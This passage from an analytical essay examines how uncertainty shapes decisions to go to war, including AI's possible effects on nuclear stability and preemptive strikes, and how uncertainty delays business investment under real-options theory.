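Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, find that missile defence also has opposing effects, because it reassures the state that owns it but protects that state from retaliation if it attacks. They expect the harmful effect to outweigh the reassurance when states care a lot about the future. A pact in which allies help only the victim of an unprovoked attack avoids this problem, provided the allies can tell who attacked first. That may be hard if the first attack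 is a cyberattack.

Only some conflicts have the structure of the strike-or-wait game. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), expecting an attack makes a state more aggressive only if it would lose little in a conflict and gain a large advantage by moving first. Otherwise, the state backs down. Spirals of fear therefore seem more likely over satellites or computer networks than over cities that both sides can destroy.

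### Less time to decide

The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could leave leaders less time to make decisions. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* how this could raise nuclear risk even if no country connected AI to its nuclear weapons. Armies want AI so they can act before an opponent can react. A nuclear state may then fear losing a conventional war before it can make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It might adopt launch on warning (firing when sensors indicate an attack, before any warheads land) or let local commanders fire nuclear weapons without further approval.

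In the game, the time left to respond can matter more than how uncertain a leader is. Suppose an alarm has a 40% chance of being real. If the leader must decide at once, waiting is worth −4 and striking is worth −3.6, so the leader should strike. Now suppose the chance is still 40%, but the leader has time to find out whether the attack is real and, if it is, to respond before it lands. Waiting is then worth 40% of −6, or −2.4, which is better than striking. More generally, if p is the chance that the alarm is real, waiting with enough time is worth −6p and striking is worth −2 − 4p. The first is never lower than the second, so a leader with enough time never does better by striking first.

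AI could also give leaders more time to consider a response by recognising a missile launch faster, as Horowitz notes. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. Better software might have caught the error. The net effect depends on whether AI speeds up detection and checking more than it speeds up attacks.

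Armed forces also have reasons to avoid the most dangerous arrangements. Horowitz argues that they want reliable weapons and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Neither commitment guarantees that the people involved will have enough time to decide.

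### Doubts about submarines and missile launchers

A state that is sure some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can wait. Submarines provide much of this assurance, but it could weaken if undersea sensing improved ten times faster, as in the scenario of Pruet and colleagues. The United States plans twelve new Columbia-class submarines. In that scenario, before the last one goes on its first patrol, the science would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

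The strike-or-wait game can represent this doubt. Suppose a government that suffers a first strike loses 7 if its submarines survive and 10 if the rival can find them. If the government thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival can find them, its expected loss is 7.6, and striking first is the better choice once the chance of attack exceeds about 56%. If it puts the chance of detection at 50%, the expected loss is 8.5 and the threshold falls to about 44%. Once it puts the chance of detection above one third, small private doubts are enough to break the peace.

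As with preventive attack, the danger comes from the higher expected loss, unless leaders plan for the worst case. A government certain of losing 8.5 would have the same threshold.

Pruet and colleagues offer the scenario as an illustration. Making the sea transparent would take more than faster science, because someone would have to build, place and maintain the sensors. Horowitz points out that monitoring even the British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known choke points, would require very large numbers of sensors and better batteries. Small underwater drones have little power, and communication is difficult under water. Faster research could also improve methods of hiding submarines.

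On land, AI could combine drone and satellite images to follow mobile missile launchers almost in real time. But an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and send their positions to its weapons, and the launchers could move before those weapons arrived. Horowitz expects these difficulties to make an attacker hesitate. Still, a government that only suspects its launchers are exposed may start moving them more often during a crisis, and its rival could mistake this for preparation to fire.

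Such doubts are hard to resolve quickly because submarines have long service lives, and a navy that discovers a weakness can't replace its fleet in a year. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count nuclear instability among the dangers of an AI race and argue that racing threatens society's ability to adapt.

### Advice that nobody can check

An AI system might tell a leader that an attack is under way without giving reasons that anyone can check in time. Its designers would have to rely on simulations to train it, because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an enemy might tamper with its data. Horowitz worries most about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. In experiments that he cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without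 one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice even when valid evidence contradicted it. An officer in Petrov's position might likewise trust a false warning despite evidence against it.

Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to go through three stages: too much trust, then too little after disappointments or accidents, and finally a realistic view. The risk is greatest in the first stage, when armed forces may deploy systems that still have serious faults. Too little trust is also dangerous, since officers may ignore a good system that correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz acknowledges that the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent to provide enough evidence to test any of this.

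Even excellent AI advisers could cause trouble if each government had its own. The two governments would receive slightly different private estimates, as the states do in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, and neither would know how alarming the other's estimate was. This problem would remain even as the systems became more accurate.

A state's willingness to take these risks depends largely on how safe it already feels. Horowitz predicts that states confident in their ability to retaliate will be slower to automate, while more vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or Pakistan, may find automation tempting. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Such a system is attractive because it makes a surprise attack on the leadership less useful, but it also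 takes the decision away from the people best placed to notice a mistake.

### Whether a disarming strike could work

All this would be most alarming if AI let one state destroy another's nuclear forces in a single strike. Fearon's 2025 chapter argues that even AGI could not do this reliably against a well-prepared opponent. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If ten submarines were at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one survived.

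The defender could make a first strike harder even without AGI. It could deploy decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, it could put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. It could also hide weapons in space or on the seabed, or smuggle them into the enemy's country. Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defences. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed for a time, and that the effort to restore a secure deterrent could itself be dangerous.

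In this argument, unpredictability makes war less likely. Nobody can test the attack, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. Fearon makes a similar point about cyberwarfare. If each side suspects the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be sure that a complex operation will work, which may make both slightly less willing to start one.

Leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller argued about preventive attack. In the same collection, Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and that mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more likely source of danger.

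A mistaken fear of attack may not be enough to cause a first strike, however. Suppose nuclear retaliation is certain, so that a state loses 90 by striking first, 95 if both sides strike and 100 if it suffers a first strike. Striking is the better choice only if the chance of attack exceeds about 95%, so even a badly frightened leader should usually wait. Now suppose the leader wrongly believes that striking would destroy most of the rival's weapons, cutting the loss to 20 if the rival was waiting and to 60 if both sides strike. The threshold falls back to one third. For a mistaken fear to lead to a strike, the leader must also overestimate the value of striking or act from panic.

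Overconfidence of this kind is easier to imagine when the target state has a small or exposed arsenal, or when both sides expect the attack to stay conventional. American bases and forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable them at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American commanders who expected this would have a reason to hit the Chinese launchers first. Fearon proposes moving and hiding American and allied missiles, as nuclear powers do with theirs, so that both sides have less to gain from striking first.

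## What past wars and war games show about uncertainty

In theory, uncertainty can cause wars or prevent them, so political scientists have turned to the historical record. Because wars are too few for fine comparisons, much of their work counts militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) draws on databases that list about 2,300 disputes but only 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997.

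There is no record of how uncertain each government was in each year, so researchers have to infer it, usually from how military and economic strength was distributed. As a result, two studies of "uncertainty" may be measuring different things.

### Near-equal rivals and crowded systems

In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) combines a one-offer bargaining model with a statistical test and finds that rivals know least about each other when they are close to equal in power, and that militarised conflict is more likely then.

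A numerical example shows why equality might matter. Suppose state A's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and A knows state B's strength only to within 50%. If A has 100 units and B has about 100, B might have 50 or 150, so A's chance of winning is either 67% or 40%. If B has only about 10, A's chance is either 95% or 87%. In the one-offer model with costs of 0.1 to each side, A risks war by making a low offer only if the two possible chances are more than 20 percentage points apart. The same percentage uncertainty about B's strength therefore creates a risk of war when the two states are nearly equal, but not when A is far stronger.

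By contrast, *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (Bas and Schub, 2016) finds that states are on average more cautious when the outcome of a war is harder to predict. Its measure of uncertainty covers any number of states, because outsiders may join a war and change its result. If three states are equally strong and A fights B, A's chance of winning is 67% with the third state's help, 50% if it stays out and 33% if it helps B. If A is ten times as strong as each of the others, its chance is between 83% and 92% whatever the third state does.

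According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of uncertainty across the international system lowers the probability of conflict from 15.6% to 9.7%, after accounting for shared borders, alliances, rivalry and type of government. The expected number of conflicts starting each year falls much further, from around 11 to less than 1. This second figure deserves more suspicion because the distribution of power among states changes slowly, so a comparison of years can easily pick up other differences between eras. Bas and Schub also tested uncertainty within regions, where the yearly number of conflicts fell to about a quarter, but some of their regional estimates of the likelihood of conflict were not statistically significant.

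Reed's findings and those of Bas and Schub may both be right, because they probably concern different kinds of ignorance. In Reed's model, one state lacks information that its rival has. In Bas and Schub's model, both rivals struggle to foresee what outsiders will do. Private information would then make conflict more likely and shared uncertainty would make it less likely, much as bargaining theory predicts. But neither test measures what governments knew, and both rely on the distribution of power, which could affect war for other reasons.

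Uncertainty about third countries can also make conflict more likely. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) finds that, from 1920 to 2001, two rivals had more disputes when a country allied to only one of them got a government supported by different groups. It attributes this to the rivals forming inconsistent estimates of each other's strength and resolve. Both can see that the government has changed, but the new government may tell its ally more than it tells the ally's enemy. Similarly, uncertainty about which countries would share their best AI models in a war could restrain both sides if they were equally unsure, but mislead one of them if they were not.

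### Leaders who like to gamble

If uncertainty restrains cautious leaders and encourages bold ones, a test that averages across all leaders could find no effect. In *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992) studied how uncertainty in the international system combines with leaders' willingness to take risks. Their dataset, *Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975*, covers nine powers, including Austria-Hungary and the United States.

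Tarar (2022), in *Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war*, shows that a slightly greater taste for risk can lead to war when a state has to guess what its rival will accept. In the same one-offer model, suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 59% or 41%. A leader of A who is indifferent to risk makes the safe offer, which is worth 0.51, instead of the low one, which is worth 0.50. A leader with a slight taste for gambling, who values a share x at x<sup>1.1</sup> (so half the prize is worth about 0.47 of the whole), prefers the low offer, and the chance of war rises from zero to 50%. If both sides knew B's strength, the same leader would settle.

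Private information and a leader's taste for risk can together cause a war that neither would cause alone. This complicates any forecast about AI, because whether a given secret is dangerous could depend on who is president.

Huth and colleagues also found that arms races, power transitions, and rivals' current and past behaviour in disputes significantly affected conflict, but that nuclear weapons had no systematic effect on whether great powers started disputes. Nuclear weapons may still deter war, since a dispute can consist of a threat that both sides expect to end peacefully. The data also stop in 1975, and with only nine powers it is hard to separate so many influences.

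An arms race may be a symptom of hostility rather than a cause of war. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) used 75 years of data from many countries and found that increases in military spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and were followed by a small, lasting decline in that risk in the long run. Military spending is fairly visible, so rivals can adjust their demands to it.

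### Forecasts of a rival's rise

Testing the theory of preventive war requires a measure of how strong leaders expected a rival to become. Bell and Johnson (2015) built such a measure in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, using a statistical model of future power. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, other states become more likely to start a war against it.

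This supports the commitment-problem explanation of war. But researchers made the forecasts with data and methods that leaders at the time didn't have. A government may have missed a rise that the model predicts, or feared one that it doesn't. A model based on past trends would be an especially poor guide to what leaders believe about AI, because informed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

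The starting balance of power matters too. Schub's *Unfair Fights*, which studied expected power shifts caused by rivals' pursuit of nuclear weapons, found that preventive conflict was most likely when a dominant state faced a weak but rising one. A dominant state has less doubt that it would win today and can expect to lose less in the fighting. This result differs from Reed's finding about near-equal rivals, although Reed was studying militarised conflict in general.

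If AI follows this pattern, a country might be more tempted to attack a rival that is far behind than one that is close. Two rivals approaching AGI at the same pace would have more reason to fear each other's secrets, but each would also risk greater losses by attacking.

Lindley's figures on relative strength suggest the opposite. The states that started preemptive and preventive wars had less than half the total power of those they attacked, which Lindley takes as a sign of desperation. Part of the difference may come from what each study counts. Lindley includes only wars with over a thousand battle casualties, which would exclude a raid such as Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor. A strong state might stop a weak rival's programme without starting a major war.

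Lindley estimates that 29% of the 79 wars were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on how they are classified. The share was higher after 1945 than in the nineteenth century. The databases record whether the attacker wanted to change the existing order or preserve it, and Lindley counts almost any attack by a state defending that order against a challenger as preemptive or preventive. They don't record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so they can't be used to distinguish preemptive wars from preventive ones.

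### Certainty that the evidence didn't justify

A government with a narrow range of estimates may be well informed or overconfident. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that certainty about an opponent's military strength promotes peace only when the evidence justifies it. When leaders and advisers exaggerate how precisely they know that strength, greater certainty can make war more likely. Schub expects this error to be most common when officials in charge of diplomacy are left out of the assessment or the leader has no combat experience.

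Schub tested the argument by measuring how much certainty officials expressed in declassified documents about Cold War crises involving the United States. This is closer to what governments believed than a count of ships and soldiers. But an adviser may write with more confidence than they feel in order to win a debate, and American officials may not be typical.

States that start wars seem to have become worse at winning them. In earlier work with Ryan Schildkraut, Lindley found that they won 73% of their wars in the 1800s but only 33% after 1945. The two assumed that a state that started a war and failed to win it had miscalculated. That goes too far, because a government that expected certain ruin from peace could reasonably accept a one-in-three chance of victory. But if most attackers expected to win, as Lindley and Schildkraut supposed, many were badly wrong. Wars may have become harder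 to predict after 1945 without leaders noticing, and uncertainty that leaders don't notice can't make them more cautious.

### Why preemptive wars are rare

In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars in the previous hundred years: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. In *Striking First*, Betts (2003) argues that such wars are rare because it is hard to know what an enemy's preparations mean. Troops moving towards a border may be about to attack, or their government may be frightened and taking precautions. Betts considers a preemptive attack justified only if intelligence that the enemy is preparing to strike is fully reliable and hitting first would really reduce the damage. He thinks governments seldom meet either condition.

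According to this explanation, unpredictability prevents preemptive wars. AI that made warnings much more reliable could remove the doubt that has so far kept governments from striking first. But such AI could also prevent an attack by showing that the other side's preparations were defensive.

Bargaining theory adds that an advantage from striking first can cause war even without uncertainty. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that this advantage makes a deal impossible only if it outweighs the costs of war, which it rarely does. For the two evenly matched states in the bargaining model, if striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 58%, the range of acceptable deals narrows from 40–60% to 48–52%. The range disappears only if that chance rises above 60%. But when the range is narrower, a smaller mistake or secret is enough to prevent agreement.

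Betts approves of only one of Reiter's three wars, Israel's in 1967. Egypt's closure of the Strait of Tiran and Arab leaders' rhetoric had given Israel about as good evidence of a coming attack as a government ever gets. Israel also couldn't keep its reserves mobilised for long, because that took too many people out of the economy. China intervened because it feared that American troops near its border would go on to attack it. Betts is almost certain that they would not have, which would mean China misjudged American intentions.

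A list of preemptive wars leaves out the crises in which governments considered striking and held back. Betts describes several such decisions about preventive war. In the early 1950s, US Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews and others promoted an attack on the Soviet Union, and in the 1960s officials weighed destroying China's nuclear facilities. Stalin died in 1953, and in the early 1970s President Nixon turned China into something close to an ally. Both changes were hard to foresee, and the United States benefited from having waited.

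The rarity of war is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a peaceful record is compatible with quite different levels of danger. If the chance of war between the superpowers had been 1% a year, they would have had a 64% chance of getting through 45 years of Cold War without one. At 2% a year the chance would have been 40%, and at 5% it would have been 10%. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that the superpowers avoided war by managing a continuously high risk. It credits direct communication, hours to make decisions, shared knowledge of each side's nuclear red lines and some distance between the great powers and the smaller states that fought on their behalf.

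AI could weaken some of these protections, especially the time to decide, so the past rate of preemptive war may not hold. A higher rate would also be hard to notice. Even if AI doubled the frequency of preemptive wars from three to six a century, more than half of all decades would pass without one. But the record does raise the burden of proof for claims that AI will make such wars more common, because Reiter found only three cases even though railways, aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons all upset earlier military calculations.

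### Europe in 1914

In July 1914, no great power could be sure whether its neighbours were mobilising to attack or to protect themselves, or who would join a war. Betts regards the war that followed as the best example of the danger of preemption. War plans depended on rapid mobilisation and attack, so once one state began mobilising, the others felt they had to follow or risk being hit first and abandoning their allies.

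This uncertainty had such severe effects because governments thought they had no time to resolve it, just as the leader in the strike-or-wait game must respond to an ambiguous alarm immediately.

Leaders were also too confident about the war itself, which Betts calls a catastrophe that grew from "mistaken hopes for a short, successful war". A government that took seriously the possibility of four years of slaughter would have had a strong reason to delay. German leaders also feared that Russia would become much stronger within a few years, which gave them a motive for preventive war. So 1914 only partly supports the claim that unpredictability is dangerous. Governments were unsure of one another's intentions, but they were willing to fight in large part because of beliefs about the war that they should have doubted.

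### Iraq in 2003

Before the American-led invasion, Saddam Hussein was far better placed than the United States to know whether Iraq had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. This was private information, and the course text *Uncertainty*, which follows the work of the economist Christopher Blattman, notes that he had many incentives to bluff about Iraq's strength. A reputation for having such weapons might deter neighbours and rebels even if the weapons no longer existed. But it also gave the United States a reason to invade, and the invaders found no stockpiles.

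The case fits Debs and Monteiro's theory of attacks on suspected programmes, but it also shows how a government can turn uncertainty into confidence. In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that there was no doubt Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. Other officials relied on the wide range of possibilities and argued from the worst case, warning that the first clear proof might be a nuclear explosion.

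Scholars still disagree about whether the administration deliberately exaggerated the threat or sincerely misread ambiguous evidence. If it exaggerated, we can learn little from its public certainty about why it chose war. If it was sincere, its main error was treating one plausible interpretation as established. More honest estimates would have included the possibility that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Betts's argument suggests that this possibility should have counted against war, because attacking first brings certain losses to prevent an attack that may never come.

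Before the invasion of Iraq, Betts argued that deterrence would probably work whether or not Saddam had unconventional weapons. Saddam had held his back in 1991, when the United States threatened dire consequences for using them. On this view, the important question was whether the United States could deter him, and better information about his stockpiles would have answered only part of it.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

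Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Outsiders knew a good deal about Iran's facilities but were unsure what its leaders intended. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an earlier post on Political Violence at Glance, had pointed out the difficulty of judging those intentions. Iran said its programme was peaceful, but it would have said the same if it wanted a bomb.

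In March, American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have one within a year or a few months. His case for war was therefore vague about the date but firm that the programme was heading toward a weapon. A government that is sure of the direction but unsure of the date can treat a wide range of dates as a reason to act early, because any delay might be too long. Someone who doubted that Iran had decided to build a bomb could conclude from the same range that there was time to find out.

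The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By then international inspectors had been unable for months to verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. Earlier strikes had damaged the nuclear programme but made what remained harder to observe, which could make another strike more attractive to a government that plans for the worst. But those strikes had also weakened Iran, making it easier to attack again. This resembles the pattern in Schub's work on nuclear programmes, and here too the ease of attacking could explain the decision without any increase in uncertainty.

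Iran bombed Amazon facilities in March, probably because they were expensive, exposed, American-owned and nearby. Damage to commercial data centres in the Gulf would do little to delay the next model from an American laboratory.

### Rehearsing a crisis over AGI

No government has yet faced a rival with AGI, so researchers ask people to act out the situation. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. They diagnose a crisis and recommend a response, guided by someone playing the National Security Advisor. Each scenario combines an immediate threat to the country's security or economy with a sign that AI is about to change much more. One scenario, "Two Moonshots", involves a Chinese crash programme and an American company's claimed breakthrough.

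The participants' call for better information about AI developments is useful evidence of what advisers would want to know, but much weaker evidence of what a government would do. Participants face no consequences for recommending an attack, whereas a president who orders one does. The exercise also represents only the American side. China's moves are scripted, so no Chinese team can misread an American precaution and respond to it, and the exercise can't show fear escalating between the two governments.

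Scenario writers also remove some of the uncertainty they want to study. Telling participants that China aims to reach AGI within 12 months settles a question that real officials might debate for most of that time.

An exercise could test the effect of unpredictability more directly. Organisers could tell a random half of the groups that China was 12 months from AGI, and tell the rest that it was equally likely to be 3 or 21 months away, which also averages 12. With enough groups, comparing how often each half recommended sabotage would show whether the added uncertainty itself made people more aggressive.

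## How uncertainty delays investment

A government considering a preventive attack should wait if it will learn more in time, because it can't take the attack back. Similar reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to build a factory. A steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, the owner will struggle to sell the plant to another steelmaker. Even computers and trucks, which many kinds of firm can use, resell for much less than they cost new. When a firm invests, it gives up the option to wait.

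### The option to wait

Suppose a project costs 100, can't be undone and is worth 110 today. Next year it will be worth either 130 or 90, with equal odds, and its value won't change after that. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year. Investing now yields 10. If the firm waits, it will invest only if the value rises to 130, which gives it an even chance of gaining 30. The average gain of 15 next year is worth 13.6 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though investing now would be profitable.

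Now suppose the project will be worth either 115 or 105. The firm would invest in both cases, so waiting only postpones an average gain of 10, which reduces its value today to 9.1. The firm should therefore invest now. The average value next year is 110 in both examples, so the delay in the first example comes entirely from its wider spread.

Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, describes this choice as a trade-off between the extra returns from committing early and the information gained by waiting. In a 1980 version of the paper, Bernanke shows that a firm should invest only if delay would cost more than the expected mistake, which is the chance that the firm will soon regret investing multiplied by how much it would then lose. In the first example, a firm that waits misses 11 in income but gains 10 by keeping its 100 for another year, so delay costs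 1 in next year's money. The firm waits, because investing now carries a one-half chance of losing 10, an expected mistake of 5.

The size of the possible gain doesn't change the advantage of waiting. If the good outcome were 150 instead of 130, investing now would yield 19.1 and waiting would yield 22.7. Both figures are higher than before, but the difference is still about 3.6.

Firms don't have to dislike risk to delay investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) points out that hedging doesn't remove the reason to wait. A firm that locked in today's value of 110 would gain 10 for certain, which is still less than the 13.6 from waiting.

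Waiting has no advantage if the firm can't postpone the decision. In Pindyck's example, a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. The firm must then invest now or never, and a gain of 10 is better than nothing. Waiting is also unnecessary if the firm can easily reverse its decision. If it could resell the project for 100 next year, investing now would be worth 14.5.

The firm also has little reason to wait if the news will take years to arrive. If it took five years to find out whether the project was worth 130 or 90, waiting would be worth only 9.3. Bernanke concludes that uncertainty doesn't delay investment unless people expect to resolve some of it soon. Uncertainty about AI that will last ten years may therefore delay less investment than uncertainty that the next model release will resolve.

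### How profitable a project has to be

The value of most projects changes continually, not just once. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a firm should invest in such a project, and the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed the approach in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). The firm should invest once the project's value reaches the threshold

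V* = βI / (β − 1),

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here V* is the lowest project value at which the firm should invest, and I is the cost of investing, which the firm can't recover. r is the interest rate on a safe asset, and σ is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. δ is the yearly return, as a share of the project's value, that the firm gives up by waiting, such as the income the project would have paid. β depends on r, δ and σ, and is always greater than 1. As σ rises, β falls towards 1 and V* rises.

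| Yearly standard deviation of the project's value (σ) | Threshold if waiting costs 4% a year (δ) | Threshold if waiting costs 8% a year (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 142 | 111 |
| 20% | 200 | 139 |
| 30% | 276 | 178 |

The table assumes that the project costs 100 and the safe interest rate is 4%. With σ at 20% and δ at 4%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth 200, twice its cost. If δ, the annual cost of waiting, rises to 8%, the threshold falls to 139. Projects that would start earning quickly are therefore less sensitive to uncertainty.

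The formula assumes that the opportunity never expires and that changes in the project's value are random. It also assumes that investors can trade assets carrying the same risk. Pindyck notes that there may be no such assets for a product unlike any existing one. A firm can still calculate a threshold in that case, but the theory no longer determines which discount rate to use.

Greater uncertainty can make a firm more valuable while reducing its investment, because the option to invest later is worth more when the range of outcomes is wider. In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell and future prices became less certain. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill later, but spent less on developing oil fields. Business investment can therefore fall even when share prices don't.

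### A pause across the whole economy

Bernanke uses an imaginary energy cartel to show how one event can stop many firms from investing. Firms can build energy-intensive machines, which earn the most if the cartel collapses and the least if it survives, or energy-saving machines, which earn a middling amount in both cases. Both kinds always make money, and uninvested funds earn nothing.

Firms may still build neither type of machine. If they give the cartel an even chance of surviving the next period, and value income in that period at 90% of income now, they stop investing when the wrong type of machine (energy-hungry if the cartel survives, energy-saving if it collapses) would earn less than 82% of what the right type would in both cases. If the cartel keeps going, firms gradually accept that it will last. They then put all the money they have saved into energy-saving machines, so the slump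 ends in a boom.

Better prospects can also stop investment in this model. Suppose energy-hungry machines come to earn a thousand times as much without the cartel and ten times as much with it, while energy-saving machines earn a hundred times as much. Every machine would be far more profitable, but firms that were investing may stop because they have much more to lose by choosing the wrong kind.

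A single firm can stop investing abruptly. In the example of the project worth 110, the firm switches from investing to waiting once the two possible values are each more than 12 away from the average. An economy usually slows more gradually, because firms are uncertain about different things and stop investing at different levels of uncertainty. If many firms are uncertain about the same thing, such as which products AI will make obsolete, more of them may stop at once.

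### Saving more and paying more for finance

Uncertainty also reduces investment through households' precautionary saving and a higher risk premium. *The cost of not knowing*, an article by Andersson, Bobasu and colleagues (2026) for the European Central Bank (ECB), finds that households at first cut back most sharply on durable goods such as cars.

When a wider range of possible outcomes makes households cautious, they may buy less, which lowers firms' expected returns. The project worth 110 pays an average of 11 a year. If weaker household spending cuts that average by a tenth, to 9.9, the project is worth 99 and the firm shouldn't build it.

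A higher risk premium can stop the same project even if its expected income doesn't change. Suppose lenders and shareholders demand a return of 12% instead of 10%. A yearly income of 11 is then worth only 91.7, less than the project costs. Unlike the option to wait, a higher risk premium can stop even investments that the firm can't postpone. The two effects can add up, since a firm that is already hesitating may also face a more cautious bank.

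### When uncertainty encourages investment

Suppose the firm must spend 10 on research this year before it can build the project. The research gives it the option to build next year for 100. If the project will be worth 115 or 105, this option is worth 9.1, so the research isn't worth paying for. If the project will be worth 130 or 90, the option is worth 13.6 and the firm should do the research. The wider spread that delayed the factory now encourages investment, because the firm can't lose more than 10.

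Economists call such opportunities growth options. Ludvigson, Ma and Ng (2021) note in *Uncertainty and Business Cycles* that other researchers have often used them to explain the dot-com boom. One theory they cite, from *Good and bad uncertainty* by Segal, Shaliastovich and Yaron (2015), separates uncertainty about how well the economy might do from uncertainty about how badly. Good uncertainty tends to raise investment, while bad uncertainty tends to lower it. Some of this difference could come from changes in the expected return instead of the spread of outcomes, since a new chance of a very good outcome raises the expected return unless other outcomes get worse.

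Evidence from the euro area is consistent with growth options. Andersson and colleagues find that uncertainty reduces spending on machinery and equipment much more than spending on intangible assets such as research and software. Intangible investment, including in AI-related technologies, has held up relatively well in recent periods of high uncertainty. This may also be because interrupting research can destroy knowledge that a firm has built up, and because firms fund more of it with their own and shareholders' money, so it depends less on credit. AI investment also includes data centres, which are physical equipment, so as a whole it may be less resilient than AI research.

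### The size of the fall

*The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009) measured US industrial production and employment after 17 jumps in stock-market volatility. Production fell by about 1% within four months, began to rebound after seven and later rose above its previous trend. Employment followed a similar pattern. By comparison, a one-percentage-point rise in the Federal Reserve's interest rate reduced production by up to 0.7%, but the fall and recovery took about two years.

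Bloom also built a model in which uncertainty makes firms pause hiring and investment. Productivity growth falls too, because workers and equipment stop moving from less productive firms to more productive ones. During the pause, firms respond less to changes in prices, so interest-rate cuts may do little to help. Once uncertainty subsides, firms make the investments they had postponed. Production then overshoots because many firms are close to the point at which they would expand. These firms invest if business improves slightly but do nothing if it worsens slightly, so more volatile conditions lead to more investment overall.

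The quick rebound depends partly on how long uncertainty lasts. In Bloom's model, a shock doubles uncertainty and has a half-life of two months, assumptions based on past jumps in volatility. Uncertainty about AI could last for years. A rebound might then take much longer, but firms would also have less reason to wait for the uncertainty to resolve.

Stock-market volatility is only an indirect sign of what managers think. *Investment and Subjective Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2022) uses a US Census Bureau survey that asked them directly. In 2016, managers of manufacturing plants gave five possible values for their 2017 sales, with a probability for each. The paper measures uncertainty at about 25,000 plants by the spread of each manager's forecast. Managers who gave wider ranges later made larger forecasting errors, which suggests their answers were meaningful.

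A rise of two standard deviations in the spread of outcomes that plant managers expected was associated with a fall of 0.53 percentage points in the investment rate, or about 6% of average investment. A rise of two standard deviations in their average expected sales growth was associated with an increase of 1.7 points, about three times as large. Differences in uncertainty explained only about 0.1% of the variation in investment between plants.

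These figures are correlations, and plants in struggling industries may have both uncertain sales and little reason to invest. Controlling for expected growth reduces the estimated effect of uncertainty by more than a quarter, though also controlling for industry and survey differences restores part of it. Better evidence that uncertainty itself matters comes from rented equipment, which plants can return if business is bad. Plants with more uncertain sales rented more equipment. If their managers had simply expected lower sales, they would probably have rented less.

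A comparison between plants can't show what happens when a whole economy becomes more uncertain, because customers and lenders may become cautious too. Andersson and colleagues estimate this broader effect for the euro area using an index of economic policy uncertainty drawn from news reports. They assume that uncertainty caused most of the index's movement in ten periods, including the Brexit referendum and the escalation of US tariffs in 2025. Under this assumption, a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty reduces business investment by 1.2% and household consumption by 0.4%, with the strongest effects after about nine months.

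The second method uses increases in the price of gold, which investors often buy when they are worried. It gives larger estimated falls, about 2% in investment and 0.7% in consumption. Under the first method, uncertainty also lowered economic growth by about 0.4 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026.

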